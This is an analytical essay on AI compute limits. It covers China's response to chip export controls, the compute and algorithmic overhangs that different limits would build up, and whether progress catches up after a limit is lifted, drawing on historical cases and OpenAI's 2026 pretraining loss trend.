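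Open models allowed more people to take part. Alibaba released over 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and anyone could adapt them. Jin and colleagues examined 1,981 open models of American and Chinese origin on a public leaderboard and found that 1,792 were adaptations, mostly by people outside the original companies. The best adaptations often matched or beat the official versions, especially among small models, which a group with a few chips can train further.

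Jin and colleagues suggest that the controls made openness more attractive to China, because others can't take away a model that is already on your own computers. But China had policies favouring open-source software long before 2022, and Meta released its models openly without any shortage of chips. A company that is behind can also gain users by giving its models away. If the controls did encourage open releases, people worldwide benefited, so comparing China with the United States would miss much of the effect.

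The controls have changed the details of China's leading methods more than the fundamentals. The best-known Chinese models are still transformers that learn from enormous amounts of text and then improve through reinforcement learning, like the American ones. DeepSeek added its own form of attention and a better way to balance experts, and Moonshot adopted a version of Muon. No neglected alternative to the transformer has taken over in China. We would expect this, because the shortage still left the leading laboratories with thousands of graphics chips, on which the transformer works well.

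### Why a worldwide limit would be different

Researchers in China could see what worked elsewhere. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model's reasoning, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek still had to work out how to build it, but it knew the approach was likely to work. A worldwide limit on compute would remove such examples.

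As a hypothetical example, suppose a Chinese laboratory becomes six times as efficient in a year, with a factor of two from its own discoveries and a factor of three from foreign methods and model outputs. If a worldwide limit slows foreign research and reduces its contribution to a factor of 1.5, the laboratory's total gain falls to threefold, even though its own researchers are just as productive. Someone who used the sixfold figure to predict progress under a worldwide limit would overestimate the gain by a factor of two.

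The controls also left more room for growth than a strict cap would. Chinese companies could smuggle chips, rent them or wait for Chinese factories to make more, and smugglers could sell better chips as each new foreign generation came out. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would have inspectors try to close all of these routes at once.

In other ways, China's experience may understate how inventive researchers would be under a worldwide compute limit. The limit would give the leading American companies the same reason to save compute, and they have more researchers and better records of past experiments than a newcomer like DeepSeek. But they would have no rival with more compute to catch up with, and the goal of catching up may have motivated Chinese laboratories as much as the shortage did.

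China's record is most useful for predicting how a compute limit would affect another country that was behind. It is much less useful for predicting the effects of a pause by the United States alone, because American companies would start ahead and have fewer foreign discoveries to copy.

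## What happens when a limit is lifted

The United States has loosened its chip controls several times but never removed them, so China's experience can't show what happens after a shortage ends. A worldwide limit might end in a single day. After two years of restrictions, AI could remain two years behind where it would have been, or it could catch up within months. The outcome depends mostly on what companies stored up during the restrictions.

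### What piles up under each limit

A compute overhang is a stock of chips that companies could use for larger training runs if the limit allowed it. Under the limit, these chips sit idle or do other work. An algorithmic overhang is a set of methods that researchers have found but no company has used at full scale. The distinction matters for security as well as the speed of progress, because someone can steal a method by copying it, which isn't possible with a data centre.

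| Kind of limit | Unused compute | Unused methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on each training run | A lot, since companies may keep buying chips | Mainly those that pay off only in larger runs |
| Ceiling on hardware | Little, unless chipmakers build up stocks | Mainly those that pay off only in larger runs |
| Cap on the share for capabilities research | A lot, in chips that now serve customers | Mainly those that pay off only in larger runs |
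| Limit on pretraining loss | Some, since better methods reach the permitted loss with fewer chips | A lot |
| Delay before companies may use new models | Little | Little, but finished models wait |
| Ceiling on runs plus restrictions on research | Depends on whether chip production continues | Least |

Reversing the cut in Larsen and Dean's example would give a company 3.4 times as much research compute, although customers who had come to rely on the extra service might slow the change.

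In December 2026, Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared three of these limits. They expect a loss limit to store algorithms, compute reallocation to store compute, and a delay on using new models to store capability. They worry most about the stored algorithms, because these could leak to other developers, or a company could break the limit and use them all at once. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post about the same proposal, Zach Stein-Perlman says that if China stole the algorithms, the United States would probably abandon the limit suddenly.

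Very short pauses store little of anything. If methods improve threefold a year, two weeks of research is worth about 4%.

### Full catch-up and no catch-up

The table shows how much effective compute differs between two simple models: no catch-up, where growth resumes at its old rate, and full catch-up, where companies return immediately to their old trend. It also includes a middle case, where research continues under the limit at half its old logarithmic rate, or about 1.7-fold a year. The example assumes that methods normally improve threefold a year, training budgets stay constant, and a limit stops companies from building anything more capable for two years. Effective compute starts at 1.

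| Time | Without a limit | No catch-up | Partial catch-up | Full catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years, just before lifting | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years, just after lifting | 9 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 years | 27 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 years | 81 | 9 | 27 | 81 |

If companies do not catch up after the limit is lifted, every model arrives two years late. If they catch up fully, a model at level 3 arrives one year late, but models at level 9 and above arrive on time. The limit then delays only the capabilities that companies would have reached while it was in force. If models become dangerous at level 27, the limit does not delay dangerous models.

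Stored compute makes the jump larger. If companies' chips also increased fivefold a year, they could train with 25 times as much compute after two years, and full catch-up would mean a 225-fold jump (25 × 9). If they only doubled their chips each year, the jump would be 36-fold (4 × 9).

A ceiling on training runs would work differently, because companies could use new methods below it. Effective compute would reach 9 while the ceiling was still in force, and only the 25-fold increase in run size would come when it was lifted. Scale-dependent methods would add to that jump. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts provides a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10^25. If the gain grows steadily between those sizes, it would be about 1.4 times as large in a 25-fold larger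 run as it was under the ceiling.

AI progress is unlikely to catch up fully after a limit is lifted. *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had done a training run of that size in 2018. It would presumably have been a good deal weaker, since researchers learned from the runs in between. Likewise, a company that has trained with 10^27 FLOP should make fewer mistakes at 10^28 than one that hasn't. AI progress also brings in revenue, investors, staff and data, which help produce more progress. A company under a limit would have less of each.

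It is just as hard to believe that there would be no catch-up, because two years of permitted research would have to produce nothing useful. This seems even less likely now that AI does much of the research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a possible burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027. If methods improved tenfold a year during a two-year loss limit, and companies used none of them, the unused methods would add up to a 100-fold improvement instead of a ninefold one.

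### Whether a later jump cancels the time gained

In 2023, thousands signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism then hosted a debate about pausing AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, nobody could be found to defend a plain six-month pause. The usual objection was compute overhang. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress would come in one sudden jump instead of gradually. That would leave less chance to find and fix problems in weaker models first.

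Over six months, better chips alone wouldn't have caused a large jump in training compute. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, it rises by 19% in six months. Larger budgets matter more, because training compute that grows fivefold a year grows about 2.2-fold in that time.

The participants had several other kinds of pause in mind:

- Supporters of a "surgical" pause wanted to wait until just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have the most useful models to study.
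- David Manheim wanted a regulator that would let small systems through quickly and examine the most advanced ones, so a pause need last only until the regulator was ready.
- Nora Belrose opposed a pause. She expected rivals in other countries to catch up, which would put governments under pressure to lift it quickly and make a gradual end difficult.
- Matthew Barnett, who is not the Barnett who catalogued 36 innovations, warned that a pause could drag on indefinitely. It would then either collapse, releasing the overhang, or need ever harsher enforcement.

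Manheim concluded afterwards that many opponents had been arguing against something supporters weren't proposing. The overhang objection, for example, is strong against a pause with a fixed end date and no plan for what follows, but much weaker against a pause that leads into lasting regulation.

Larsen and colleagues accept that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, but say this is harmful overall only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. They add that the jump may never come, because the limit could last or governments could lift it gradually.

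That is the right comparison, but it doesn't show which side is larger. In the partial catch-up example, companies reach level 9 a year late, but they also pass from level 1 to level 3 almost overnight. *Cruxes for overhang* argues that time is worth more to safety researchers when models are close to the dangerous level, because they have better models to study and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. A year gained early could therefore be worth less than a few months lost later. But a government that needs the year to secure data centres or pass a law can use it whatever models exist at the time. I expect the answer to differ between limits that store 3-fold and limits that store 225-fold.

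### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs were common, they should appear in the history of other technologies. An outside event would interrupt a steady trend, and progress would then surge as people used inputs that had improved in the meantime. A search through several hundred graphs of technological progress found only one case that comes close.

Progress on the land speed record stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record then rose very quickly for two years, though not quite back to its old trend. The slow arrival of jet engines on the civilian market explains much of the delay. Few people were trying to break the record, and the cars cost at most tens of millions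 of dollars, so the sport may be a poor guide to AI, an industry with far more money.

Progress in optical cables also stalled and then caught up, but for technical reasons. One new generation of cable needed three changes to work together, while earlier generations had mostly needed one. Prohibition, which ended in 1933 after 13 years, is a rare example of a ban that was almost wholly reversed, but nobody seems to have usable data on whether alcohol then suddenly became cheaper to make.

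Catch-up might be rare for several reasons. Governments often replace a ban with lighter rules instead of removing it. When scientists ended their 1974 moratorium on experiments with recombinant DNA, they adopted strict guidelines. Investors and students may also move to other fields during a ban, and students are especially slow to come back. Finally, a ban can reduce demand for the input that is supposed to accumulate while it lasts. AI companies buy a large share of the world's advanced chips, so restricting them could reduce demand for chips, while a ban on jet-powered racing would probably have little effect on demand for jet engines.

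The last of these reasons is weaker for some AI limits than for others. Under a cap on capabilities research, companies would keep buying chips to serve customers, so the input would keep growing. The search also found few outside interruptions, so it supports the claim that such pauses are unusual more strongly than the claim that they end without a jump.

### OpenAI's sudden fall in loss

A more recent candidate comes from AI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published pretraining losses for 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of fourfold to tenfold,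 depending on how one fits the trend.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI was using up a backlog. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers went on finding improvements and its stock of chips grew. Around March 2026 it finished a model nicknamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It then trained larger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

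A rough calculation shows how much difference a backlog could make. If the stall began in February 2024, loss fell by about 0.04 during the stall and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. The average over both periods is about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the earlier rate rather than seven times. The earlier rate is also probably too low for a fair comparison, because it includes the stall.

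The main rival explanation is AI labour, which Davidson estimates has made AI research about twice as fast. If so, we would expect faster progress in pretraining too. The fall in loss should slow in 2027 if it comes from a backlog, which will run out, but continue or speed up if it comes from AI labour.

Anthropic's figures somewhat support the backlog explanation. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. If AI labour explained all of the speedup, we might expect a similar change in trend at both companies. But the companies measure loss on different data, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

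Some of the break may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small and that, with GPT-4o, the company changed how it splits text into tokens. If the published figures don't correct for that change, it could have made the old trend look too flat by hiding earlier improvement.

The chart also doesn't show how much of the fall came from better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which OpenAI hasn't published. He also mentions that companies adjust the share of code in the training data. Since the test sample is code, adding more code to the training data could lower this loss without improving the model as much in other ways.

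The backlog seems to best explain the timing, with AI labour contributing an unknown share. If so, this is the closest we have to a measured overhang in AI. However, as with the optical cables, technical problems caused the stall, and OpenAI could watch its rivals succeed during it.

According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a matching jump in overall capability. METR researchers suggest that models had meanwhile become better at using long outputs to work through problems, which raised their benchmark scores while loss hardly changed. Lifting a limit on pretraining alone might likewise cause a sharp fall in loss but a smaller change in what models can do, because companies would have spent the years under the limit improving everything else.

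### Whether efficient methods would last

Companies can keep using the methods they learned under a compute limit after it is lifted. A company that has learned to train with a third less compute will still want that saving when it can train larger models, and will probably use it to make them even larger. The Muon optimizer, for example, came from a contest for training tiny models and was later used to train a model with a trillion parameters.

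Research effort is more likely to return to its earlier direction. When a limit ends, compute becomes less scarce, so methods that save it become less valuable. Cotton machinery's share of patents had nearly returned to its old level two years after the American Civil War, and rare-earth patenting subsided once China removed its restrictions.

Davidson's invented figures show how the choice of methods could change. At 10^20 FLOP, a laboratory would prefer a method with a 1.5-fold gain at both scales to mixture-of-experts, which gives a 1.1-fold gain. At 10^25 FLOP, mixture-of-experts gives a four-fold gain and becomes the more valuable method, which would also change where researchers look next. The laboratory could still use both methods. Together they would give a six-fold gain if the gains multiplied, but somewhat less in practice because improvements tend to overlap.

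Davidson also describes a test that could show how much a company's new methods depend on scale. In his example, a 2026 model trained with three times the compute of its predecessor is about 3.3 times as efficient as it would have been with the old methods. With only the predecessor's compute, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient. Before lifting a limit, a regulator could ask for such tests at several permitted sizes to estimate how large the jump would be.

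A long limit might have more lasting effects than a short one, because students would have trained in small-scale research and chipmakers might have designed hardware for it. But it is uncertain how much researchers would change what they work on. *Cruxes for overhang* expresses doubt that people who scale up training can easily switch to inventing algorithms. If they can't, a short limit would redirect fewer people than its supporters hope, and there would be less of a shift to reverse.

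Lifting a compute limit threatens newcomers' competitive position more than it threatens the use of their methods. A group that could train the largest legal model under a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would be far behind again as soon as its rivals could use all their chips.

### Lifting the limit in steps

A government that can control how fast a limit rises can choose between the two catch-up models. In the example where companies have stored ninefold better methods after two years, the rule could then let effective compute grow ninefold a year. It would reach 9 after three years and 81 after four, the same level as without a limit, so companies would catch up completely, but over two years instead of at once. If the rule allows only threefold growth a year, they stay two years behind, as if they had stored nothing.

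Smaller steps would also let researchers study each generation of models before the next one arrives. *Cruxes for overhang* recommends deciding in advance what will follow a ceiling on training compute, ideally safety audits of training runs or a ceiling that rises gradually.

Keeping control is difficult while the stock of unused methods remains. Every company would know that it could immediately build something much better, and so would anyone who had stolen its methods. A rule based on effective compute would require regulators to measure algorithms that companies want to keep secret. Belrose's 2023 objection also applies, since a foreign rival that was catching up would make each further year of waiting harder to defend.

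Lifting a limit gradually would probably preserve more of the interest in efficiency, because saving compute remains valuable to companies as long as each new ceiling is lower than they would like. A fixed end date reduces that interest, possibly before the date arrives. A company that knows it can train a model 25 times as large next January has little reason to spend this autumn perfecting a small one.
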